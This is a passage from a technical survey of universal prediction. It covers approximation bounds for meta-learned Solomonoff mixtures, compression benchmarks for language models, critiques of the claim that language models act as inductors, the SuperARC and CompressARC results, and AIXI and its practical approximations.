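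This partly answers the question of which universal machine to use, since the data can select one. But someone still has to choose the hyperprior, and a bad choice can make the regret bound as large as a bad machine can. Hierarchical Solomonoff induction is also as incomputable as the original. Young's claim that it is the ideal way to learn from unordered documents assumes that a program can approximate the mixture behind any such collection. Mathematicians have proved that assumption for sequences of real numbers but not yet for strings.

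### Small average errors and large rare ones

A trained network only comes close to the mixture. Li and Teng call the shortfall η and measure it by D(ξ‖ρ), the network's expected excess log loss over the mixture on a whole sequence, in bits. They then ask how much of the mixture's guarantee survives in an environment of prior weight w. Let S be the expected total of the squared errors in the network's probabilities, added up over all symbols and steps. Their first theorem states that

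S ≤ 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.1 is a rounded value of e ln 2/(e − 1). The first term is of the same order as the bound for the exact mixture, and the second is the penalty for approximating it.

If w is 2^(-20) and η is 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,049, over 50 times as large. A similar theorem holds for log loss, with a constant of 1.6 in place of 1.1. The exact mixture loses at most 20 bits more than a predictor that knows the environment, and the network loses at most about 1,700 bits more.

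Li and Teng show with a construction that the penalty can occur. For example, suppose an environment prints a particular string of 20 bits and then 0s forever, and the mixture gives this 20-bit opening a probability of 2^(-20), or about one in a million. A predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 1,048 bits as long as the 0s continue. Each altered prediction adds at most 1 bit of divergence, but only in about one sequence in a million, so together the 1,048 changes add less than 0.001 bits to the expected loss. In the environment itself, however, the opening always occurs, so the predictor loses a full bit on each of the 1,048 zeros, and its total squared error rises by 524.

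Under the universal prior, an environment of complexity K has a weight of about 2^(-K), so the bound is of order K + η × 2^K. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments reach this order, however small η is. With η at 0.001, and leaving constants aside, the second term exceeds the first once complexity reaches about 14 bits. For a 100-bit environment, the second term is about 10^27, which makes the bound too weak to be useful in practice. Li and Teng construct a different bad predictor for each environment, so their proof doesn't show that one predictor fails in all of them or that training tends to produce such predictors.

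The result is very different when the error is averaged over environments drawn from the prior. The network's average error is then exactly the mixture's average error plus the squared difference between their predictions, which is at most 0.69η. The equality holds because the mixture's prediction at every step is the weighted mean of the environments' predictions, and the average squared distance from a set of numbers to any point is their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point. The constructed predictor stays within the 0.69η limit because its extra error of 524 in an environment of weight 2^(-20) adds only 0.0005 to the average. A test that drew its environments from the training prior would hardly distinguish this predictor from the exact mixture.

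An equivalent result holds for log loss, but not for every measure of error. If the error is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, as in the sharper convergence result that Hutter cites, the average can rise by an amount of order √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

### When the test differs from the training

Most uses of a predictor fall somewhere between a single environment and the whole prior. Li and Teng therefore consider a test prior that gives each environment at most C times its weight in training. They compare the network with the mixture built for the test prior and show that its average excess error is at most

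0.69 × (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))².

With C = 1 this is the average-case result, and with C = 1/w it covers a single environment.

| C | Limit for the exact training mixture | Limit for a network with η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 32 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 13.9 | 941 |

For a family of tasks, C depends on the family's total share of the training prior. A family with a 1% share has C = 100, even if each task in it is extremely rare, and the approximation adds little to the limit. Developers can also raise the share of tasks they care about. If they devote a tenth of the training to a family, C is at most 10 and the limit is 2.6, assuming η is still 0.001 for the new training mixture. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further on new tasks. Mixing in some of the original data protects performance on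 the old tasks but raises the limit for the new ones.

The theorem also implies that the choice of universal machine matters more for an approximation than for exact Solomonoff induction. If two machines can each simulate the other with a 10-bit interpreter, exact induction on one loses at most 10 bits more than on the other. For an approximation, C can be as large as 4^10 (the last row of the table).

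Li and Teng suggest two ways to protect rare environments. Developers who know the category of each training sequence can minimise the excess loss of the worst category instead of the average. Without such labels, they can minimise the average of the squared log loss of whole sequences, which penalises very bad predictions more heavily. This replaces the term η/w in the bound with its square root, about 32 in the example, and adds a term that grows like the logarithm of the sequence length. However, η is now the shortfall on the squared loss, and a value of 0.001 may be harder to reach.

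### Capacity, optimisation and data

The theory of meta-learning assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds the right parameters and that data is unlimited. Real training does not fully meet any of these assumptions.

A six-layer transformer performs a fixed number of successive operations for each prediction, whereas a BrainPhoque program can run for 1,000 steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a transformer that imitated the bounded prior directly would need about as many layers as the programs have steps, and enough width to follow many programs at once. Shortcuts can reduce these requirements for some computations. Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that a limited context window also puts a lower bound on η that training cannot remove. In the suffix-tree experiment, the smaller networks predicted well only when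 the trees were shallow or the contexts short, which were also the most common cases in training. This is consistent with Li and Teng's account of errors concentrated in rare environments, although the smaller networks' errors came from limited capacity rather than a deliberate construction.

Training can also fail to find good parameters even when they exist. Recurrent networks with an added tape have more storage than plain ones, yet they were among the worst on the suffix trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues think these networks probably never learned to use the tape.

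Li and Teng prove that, with limited data, η is very likely to be close to the shortfall caused by capacity and optimisation, and that the chance of a worse result falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate of that fall depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 256-bit sequence is possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(-256), so the guarantee needs more than 2^500 training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues used about 2^26, and their networks still did well on suffix trees, presumably because they generalise across similar sequences, which the proof doesn't take into account.

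Nobody can measure η directly for a mixture of programs, because training gives only the total loss, H(ξ) + η, and the entropy H(ξ) is unknown. Suwandi points out that a low loss, or even the lowest a given type of network can reach, therefore does not establish that η is small. The suffix trees are an exception because context tree weighting computes the exact mixture.

Even a network with η = 0 has no guarantee on sequences that its training distribution could not produce. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their errors were often about ten times those of the other architectures. LSTMs performed best. The transformers had matched context tree weighting almost perfectly on short sequences, but unlike context tree weighting, which works at any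 length, the method they had learned did not carry over to longer ones. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* attributes the failure mainly to the way these transformers encode each symbol's position, since they had never trained on positions beyond 256. For internet text, nobody knows exactly which environments the training distribution contains, so it is hard to tell whether a language model that handles a new task well is applying its learned prior or benefiting from its architecture.

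## What compression tests show about language models

A language model's log loss can be measured on any data, even though its prior can't be read off its parameters. Delétang and colleagues measured it by using language models as compressors. The model supplied probabilities for each next token, and an arithmetic coder used them to narrow its interval. The data were a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The model's parameters were fixed and it kept no context between pieces, so anything it learned about a particular photograph came from the pixels it had already seen in that patch.

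The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The first four rows show results for standard compressors working on whole files. PNG is designed for images and FLAC for audio. The small transformer was trained only on Wikipedia, while Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla were trained on large text collections.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
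|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%, which don't match the results table.) The small transformer more than doubled the size of the same images, because it kept making confident predictions suited to Wikipedia. Chinchilla's compression improved over the course of each piece, as expected of a network that learns in context. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that some images or recordings were in the training data, encoded as text.

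### Counting the model

The last column counts the model as the first half of a two-part code. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of text being compressed. It saves about 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes before the savings matched its own size. With model size included, the 3.2-million-parameter transformer is the best text compressor in the table. Delétang and colleagues found that every dataset size has a best model size, beyond which additional parameters enlarge the model by more than they shrink the compressed data.

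Prequential coding is another way to count description length. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, and both train it on each piece of data after encoding or decoding it. The sender doesn't have to send the parameters, since the receiver can reconstruct them. The total length is the length of the training program plus the log loss accumulated during training. A huge network can therefore have a fairly short description, though describing Chinchilla this way would mean including the encoded length of its training text.

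For either method, the code length depends on the model's predictions, not on how it arrives at them. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models' scores on tests of ability rise almost linearly with how well they compress outside text. This suggests that good predictions are useful, but it doesn't show whether the models weight programs by length.

### The case for language models as inductors

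*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. For any text x, the paper constructs a program from the language model's weights, the arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The program prints x and then uses the seed to generate a continuation. Each such program contributes to the universal prior M(x), so the sum of their contributions over all seeds is a lower bound on M(x). Lower log loss shortens the arithmetic code and raises this bound.

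This proves that the surrogate is a lower bound on M(x) and that training can raise it. It doesn't prove that the surrogate gets close to M(x), and there is reason to think it stays far below. Wan and Mei assume an overhead of about two bits per token, but an ordinary arithmetic coder needs about two bits for the whole message. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a program using the ordinary coder would be almost 2,000 bits shorter, so M(x) would exceed the surrogate by a factor of roughly 2^2000.

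They point out that the overhead is the same for every token and cancels when the predictions are normalised. But that only recovers the language model's own probabilities. Showing that these resemble Solomonoff's would require knowing that the ratio of the surrogate to M is about the same before and after the next token. Lower bounds alone can't show this, for the same reason that the estimated predictions in a program search can rise or fall.

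The weights are also missing from the program's length, because Wan and Mei build them into the universal machine. The invariance theorem allows this, since changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. For Chinchilla, that constant could be as large as 1.1 trillion bits, far more than the information in any text it will be asked to continue. The construction requires only a computable source of probabilities, so it would work just as well for Laplace's rule. Sterkenburg's objection that anything can be called an approximation therefore applies here too.

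Wan and Mei also conclude from the theory that the few worked examples in a model's prompt should be ones where the model had little confidence in the right answer. Models, especially smaller ones, classified spam, emotions and news better with these examples than with high-confidence ones. The advice is useful, but many other theories of learning would also suggest showing a learner what it doesn't yet know.

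*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) offers hypotheses but no proof. Young and Witbrock note that neural networks can in principle emulate any Turing machine, and that a randomly initialised network seems to contain many small subnetworks, some of which already suit the task. Training might strengthen the useful subnetworks much as Bayes's rule raises the weight of successful hypotheses. As counterevidence, they cite experiments in which transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but worse as memory requirements grew.

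Their fallback hypothesis is that transformers may be mixtures over simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. An automaton can continue a repeating pattern, but it can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. A good mixture of such machines might compress text and photographs very well without resembling a mixture over all programs.

### What low log loss is evidence of

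Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that low log loss shows only that a model has found statistical regularity. The model with the lowest expected loss reproduces the source's probabilities, whatever they are, and the loss has no term for programs or their lengths. A network trained on the output of random programs can learn to favour short ones, but that preference comes from the generator people built to produce the training data.

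The argument is sound, and more modest than the paper's title. Zenil and colleagues accept that a transformer could learn a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, but deny that minimising log loss guarantees it.

The first experiment is meant to show that a predictor can code a sequence well without finding the rule that generated it. It drew on a collection of 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences. Each predictor received the first 16 bits from one of 48 chosen rules and was tested on the next 64. Context tree weighting had a much lower log loss than a small transformer (0.81 against 6.89 bits per bit), yet both got only about 54% of the later bits right. Predictors that searched the list of rules did better, and a mixture that weighted the rules by program length reached 65%.

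However, a mixture that gave every compatible rule equal weight reached 75% and had the lowest log loss, 0.70. The advantage came from having a list that contained the right answer, and length weighting made the predictions worse. The transformer had trained only on the 16 bits, and Zenil and colleagues don't present it as a stand-in for a large language model.

### Twenty-six models predicting digits

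The newest measurements comparable to Delétang and colleagues' rates come from the second experiment. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The streams came from 177,591 simple programs: constants, short repeating patterns, and rules that compute each digit from the previous one or two. "Output 1 forever" is 3.58 bits long and a rule using the previous two digits is 20.43 bits long, so the prior makes the first about 117,000 times as probable as the second.

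The test compared language models with a Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit only from how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 1/10 can never fall more than log2(10), or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, every language model was further behind than that on its worst stream. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Giving every possible digit equal probability would have used only 38 bits in total, so the worst model must have repeatedly given very low probability to the digit that came next.

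This is a poor result, but 3.32 bits is a strict standard for a universal mixture, and it follows from the weight of 1/10 that Zenil and colleagues chose. If the shortest program for the code were 100 bits long, Solomonoff induction could trail the code by up to 100 bits, but it could not keep falling further behind forever. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the standard settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind. Three others that Zenil and colleagues followed kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against them, though 256 digits may be too few to distinguish a steadily growing gap from a large constant one.

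Zenil and colleagues also asked whether the models' predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs. They rejected this possibility in 80 of 91 tests. Exact Solomonoff induction would be rejected too, because it gives weight to programs outside the list, such as "twenty 1s, then 2s forever".

The results depend on how the models are tested. Zenil and colleagues used only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them, which for one model discarded up to 83% of the total probability. In one family of models, larger versions seemed to follow the program-length prior more closely, but most of that trend disappeared when the digits had spaces between them. They conclude that they have not established any effect of model size, and they say their results apply only to these models reading digits in this format.

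### SuperARC

Some of the same researchers had already built a public test on similar ideas, *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026). In some tasks, models specialised in time series had to predict the last digit of a sequence. In others, language models had to write formulas or programs that reproduce sequences of increasing difficulty. On binary sequences that have a simple rule but look irregular, the best time-series model, Lag-Llama, predicted 70% of final digits, and two others barely reached 50%. When ChatGPT wrote a program that produced the right sequence, the program usually just printed the digits.

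The main score comes from a task with 100 short binary sequences, for each of which a language model must supply a formula. The score is

a₁r₁ + a₂r₂/10 + a₃r₃/100,

where r₁ is the share of correct formulas that do more than copy, r₂ the share that list the positions of the 1s, and r₃ the share that copy the sequence out. Each factor a is between 0 and 1 and rewards formulas that are simple compared with the sequence. ChatGPT-4.5 listed positions every time, with an a₂ of 0.419, so it scored 0.042.

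| System | Other correct formulas | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

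The rival in the last row combines two methods. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) estimates the probability of each short string under the universal prior by running a very large number of small programs and recording how often they output that string. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) splits a longer string into blocks, looks up their CTM complexity estimates and adds them, with a small correction for repeated blocks.

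Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that BDM "would achieve" a perfect score "by design", so the score isn't a test result in the usual sense. They put AIXI in the same row, although no computer can run it. The score also uses BDM to measure simplicity, which means that BDM is being judged by its own measure.

The zeros are also hard to interpret. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues read them as a sign that newer models have become worse at abstraction while improving on tests designed around people. But a model can earn 0.007 just by copying out a short string, and it is hard to believe that ChatGPT-5.2 can't do that. Perhaps the newer models tried to write real formulas and got them wrong, or the way the test asked for and checked answers didn't suit them. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The test also penalises some correct answers, because many binary strings have no shorter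 description, and copying them is about the best that even an ideal compressor can do.

The models scored much higher when the test included sequences of ordinary integers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas and therefore leave integers out of the main ranking. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also removes the sequences on which the models scored best.

The newest models in the ranking are ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Neither the ranking nor the test of 26 open models covers Anthropic's Fable models, OpenAI's Astra models or Google's Gemini 4.

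### The best reply

Defenders of the inductor view can argue that a model must run a program to achieve a low loss on some texts, even though log loss is defined without reference to programs. One example is a text full of multiplications of randomly chosen four-digit numbers. A predictor that knows only which digits tend to appear together incurs a loss of around three bits on most digits of each answer, or more than 20 bits on an eight-digit product, while one that carries out the multiplication incurs almost none. If the model hasn't seen these multiplications before, memory can't explain the difference. Low loss on such text is therefore evidence that the model is running a program, but low average loss on Wikipedia may not be, because few tokens there depend on calculation.

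Language models have also helped to solve problems whose answers were not in their training data. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved Paul Erdős's 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers using ChatGPT, which supplied the main idea. In the same article, Zenil says that deep learning's advocates have turned out to be more right than he expected, and that what language models do to compress sometimes goes beyond pattern matching. He adds that the systems behind the recent proofs are no longer language models alone, because they are connected to symbolic tools.

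A model that writes programs, runs them and keeps those that fit the data is searching a space of programs, whether the programs run inside the network or in a tool it calls. The reply is a strong argument against the claim that language models find only surface statistics. It is weaker support for Wan and Mei, because a system can use programs without giving shorter ones more weight.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

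*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* tests what compression can do when a model cannot rely on memorised training data. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, its system, CompressARC, trains a new, randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone.

The method searches for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer grid. The program feeds random numbers into the network, which outputs probabilities for the colour of every cell. The program then draws the colours from these probabilities. One seed determines the numbers that enter the network, and a second is chosen so that the drawn colours match the known grids exactly. Training adjusts the network to minimise an estimate of the seeds' combined length, made up of a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the first seed and the log loss on the known grids for the second. Neither term depends on the missing answer,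 so the network fills in that grid using whatever rule helped it compress the others.

After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses each. An ordinary image network trained only on the example pairs of the same puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. OpenAI's o3, trained on text from across the internet, had scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

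In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver must colour each box according to its direction from the centre. After training, nearly all of the network's input carried no information. The rest encoded the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is roughly how a person would state the rule.

The loss counts the two seeds but not the network's weights, so CompressARC can't be said to find the shortest program. At two bytes each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, while a full 30-by-30 grid in ten colours takes about 3,000 bits to write out directly. The preference for simple rules must come partly from the network itself, which its designers built to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike. The system fails on puzzles that need operations they didn't build in, such as extending a pattern over a long distance. Even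 so, a fifth of the evaluation puzzles is a lot to solve with no examples from any other puzzle. The U-Net solved only 0.75%, so training on a single puzzle doesn't normally work this well.

### Structure for a bounded observer

Total code length counts both the regularities a predictor has found and the noise that is left. In January 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure, epiplexity, that separates the two for an observer with limited computing time. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimises its own length plus its expected log loss, among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit. That program's expected log loss measures the part of the data that looks random to this observer.

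A cryptographic generator can stretch a secret random seed of 256 bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can average over all 2^256 seeds. If the generator's code takes 2,000 bits, that observer's model has about 2,000 bits of structure and a log loss of 256 bits. If the generator is secure, an observer with limited time can't distinguish its output from coin tosses. That observer's best program treats each bit as a fair coin toss, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the log loss is the full million bits.

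Solomonoff induction can predict the generator's output, but no feasible predictor can, and that includes every language model. A language model's failure to predict this output is therefore not evidence against it as an approximate inductor, meaning a computable predictor that works as a bounded version of Solomonoff induction.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the course of training, using the same idea as prequential coding. As a network learns, its loss per token falls towards a final level, and the total loss above that level approximates the information the network has absorbed. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. A network can therefore absorb very different amounts of information from two datasets even if its final loss is the same on both. The measure doesn't show whether that information consists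 of word associations or algorithms.

### Telling the two apart

Zenil and colleagues suggest comparing sequences that look alike statistically but come from programs of different lengths. The counting sequence that context tree weighting fails to learn is a simple case, since an inductor's total loss on it levels off. That sequence will be in a language model's training data, so the test needs freshly generated programs. These programs should also run quickly, or the test will have the same problem as the cryptographic generator. If a model's total loss levels off on many such sequences, and does so sooner on those from shorter programs, the model is doing something that a purely statistical compressor can't.

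Testing whether a language model weights programs by their length, as Solomonoff induction does, is more demanding. When two programs fit the data so far and one is five bits longer, an inductor should favour the shorter one's continuation by about 32 to 1. Nobody knows which universal machine a language model would correspond to, so on any single puzzle one could choose the program lengths to fit the model's odds. But the lengths should be roughly additive across puzzles. If the model's odds imply that one rule takes 6 bits and another takes 9, a program that applies both should take about 15 bits, plus a few to combine them. One could estimate the lengths of simple rules from the model's odds on some streams and use them to predict its odds on others. There is no reason to expect a statistical compressor, or a model that has merely memorised familiar patterns, to pass this test.

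Longer streams would help answer the question that 256 digits left open. Over tens of thousands of symbols, an inductor's deficit against a simple code should level off at some constant. Each of these tests would have to give the same result with and without spaces between the digits; otherwise, it may be measuring how the model tokenizes numbers.

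## How a predictor becomes an agent

In all the tests on digit streams, the model's predictions did not affect the next digit. Legg calls this the passive case and compares it to predicting where the planets will appear in the sky. A chess player is in the active case, because each move affects what the opponent does next.

An agent's history alternates between its actions and the environment's responses. In the standard setting, each response consists of an observation and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. To choose well, the agent has to predict what would follow from several actions, but it sees the results of only the one it takes.

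### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to this setting. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the formula for its action at step t, which can be split into two lines:

W = the sum of 2^(-length of q) over all programs q that print o₁r₁ … oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ

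aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × W

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. W is the universal prior with actions as an input. It covers the real history and one imagined future of m + 1 steps, so a program that got any past observation or reward wrong contributes nothing.
2. The square bracket is the total reward in that future.
3. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, using W as the weight.
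4. Each max assumes that the agent will pick the best action at that later step, given what it will have seen by then.
5. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, sees the result and repeats the whole calculation.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and only two programs fit the history so far. In both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 in the first program and 1 in the second. The second program is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the first one's weight, and the expected reward from pulling the right lever is 0.2. An agent with one step left should therefore pull the left lever. With ten steps left, pulling the left lever every time yields 5. Trying the right lever first, then using whichever lever is better, yields 10 with probability 0.2 and 4.5 with probability 0.8, an average of 5.6.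 Exploring has the higher expected reward whenever more than four steps remain.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It explores only when what it learns is likely to raise its later reward, and it stops once it is certain enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts this with agents that receive a bonus for anything new.

The error bound for prediction also applies to agents. Veness and colleagues show that for any sequence of actions, the total expected squared error is at most K(μ) ln 2. But the bound covers only the results of actions the agent takes, and accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. For example, an environment might give a reward only when the agent enters a random 20-bit password. An agent that expects no reward is right about almost every attempt, yet it needs about 500,000 attempts on average to find the password. Legg notes that in some settings, an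 agent cannot converge to optimal behaviour at a rate comparable to Solomonoff's result for prediction.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a partial remedy for the problem of bad universal priors. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights and acts as if that environment were the true one, so it sometimes tries actions that it would reject if it averaged over all environments.

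### Seeing an action and taking it

AIXI's programs receive the actions as input and don't predict them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses an example with two boxes to show what goes wrong with a simpler design, in which one predictor is trained on complete histories, including actions, and the system takes whichever action is predicted to come next.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from recordings of the expert, which don't show where the prize is until the expert opens a box. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

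Now the predictor has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. If it updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The real chance that the prize is in box 1 is still 1/2, because the predictor's choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about the boxes.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds the remedy into a universal mixture. Each hypothesis p predicts both actions and observations, but only the observations change its weight:

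new weight of p ∝ old weight of p × the probability p gave to the observation, given the history and the action taken.

The update leaves out the probability that p gave to the action. In the example, both hypotheses about the prize keep a weight of 1/2 after the choice, and the predicted chance of a prize is 1/2. If a frog then appears in box 1, the weight of "prize in box 1" drops to zero, as it should. Statisticians call an action treated this way an intervention.

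Without the remedy, an agent can also form a habit from its own chance actions. Suppose two programs start with equal weights and make the same predictions about the world, but one predicts that the agent will go left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the agent happens to go left four times and counts this as evidence, the odds become 6,561 to 1 for the first program, and the agent will go left nearly 90% of the time from then on, even though it has learned nothing about the world. Under Ortega's rule, the odds stay even.

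The same mistake can affect a language model trained on conversations with restaurant staff who knew the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine such a model outputting a guess that cheeseburgers are available and then treating its own output as evidence that they are. The problem disappears if the model's input includes everything the expert saw, since the choice then adds no information. The remedy also requires knowing what causes what, because if opening a box put the prize there, updating on the choice would be correct.

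*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts with a single universal mixture. The mixture's weights shift towards hypotheses that assign high probability to the actions the agent has taken. The agent can fail to learn an environment that copies each action back, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor fails on some sequences of doubled bits. This failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can compute, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose one. Normalising the mixture restores learning in deterministic environments.

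Ortega then designs an agent that needs no reward. At certain points a coin toss decides whether the world writes the next action, as a demonstration, or the agent supplies it. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen, so the demonstrations are a fair sample of the cases it will face. Suppose the world's program has a prior weight of 2^(-100), the coin is fair and there is one right action each time. The expected number of actions that differ from what the world would have written is then at most 70, however long the interaction lasts. If the agent must act nine times out of ten, the limit rises to about 620. Ortega states that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety, and it no longer applies if someone uses information the agent lacks to choose which cases to demonstrate.

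### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2008 Legg wrote that attempts to scale these ideas down had not yet produced practical algorithms that the mainstream had adopted. Veness, Ng and colleagues then built MC-AIXI-CTW, which *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

Its predictor is context tree weighting. The agent adds each action's bits to the context but doesn't update the trees' counts for them, so actions affect the predictions without serving as evidence.

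The planner replaces AIXI's exhaustive search. In a maze with four actions and 16 possible observations, looking eight steps ahead means considering about 280 trillion futures, even without counting rewards. The planner samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them, using the predictor to supply the environment's responses. It stores the results in a tree, and at each step of a simulation it picks the action with the highest value of

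average total reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C × √(log T / Tₐ),

where T is the number of earlier visits to that point in the tree, Tₐ is how often the planner tried action a there, and C sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Beyond the edge of the tree it acts at random until it reaches the horizon, then updates the averages along the path. The predictor learns from the imagined responses during a simulation and then undoes the changes, so a plan can take into account what the agent would find out.

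The table shows what the agent needed for near-optimal play in eight small games. The last column gives the reward with a simpler planner that compares only first moves and plays randomly after that.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward per step | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
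| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the game Tiger, one door hides gold with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the other door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one report and +6.7 after two matching reports, so a good player accepts the penalty for listening at least twice before opening a door. In the extended version, the agent starts in a chair and must be sitting to hear the tiger and standing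 to open a door. The simpler planner fails in this version. Planning made little difference in most of the other games, and Veness and colleagues think that learning an accurate model mattered more.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could be compared. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, in which MC-AIXI-CTW could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

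Its predictor used at most the last 96 bits of history, which is less than four steps of Pac-Man, and Veness and colleagues considered real images or sound out of reach. They also had to add random exploration by hand, because the agent could plan only 2 to 12 steps ahead. An agent that plans three steps ahead in the lever example never tries the right lever. AIXI's automatic exploration depends on a long planning horizon, so the approximation lost much of that exploration. Later work extended the predictor. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), for example, allows logical statements about the history in the predictor's contexts.

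### Rewarding compression progress

When external rewards are rare, an agent may have to act for a long time without any sign of what is useful. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes adding an internal reward. The agent stores its whole history and keeps trying to compress it better. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved on the stored data. It then looks for actions that will lead to more such savings.

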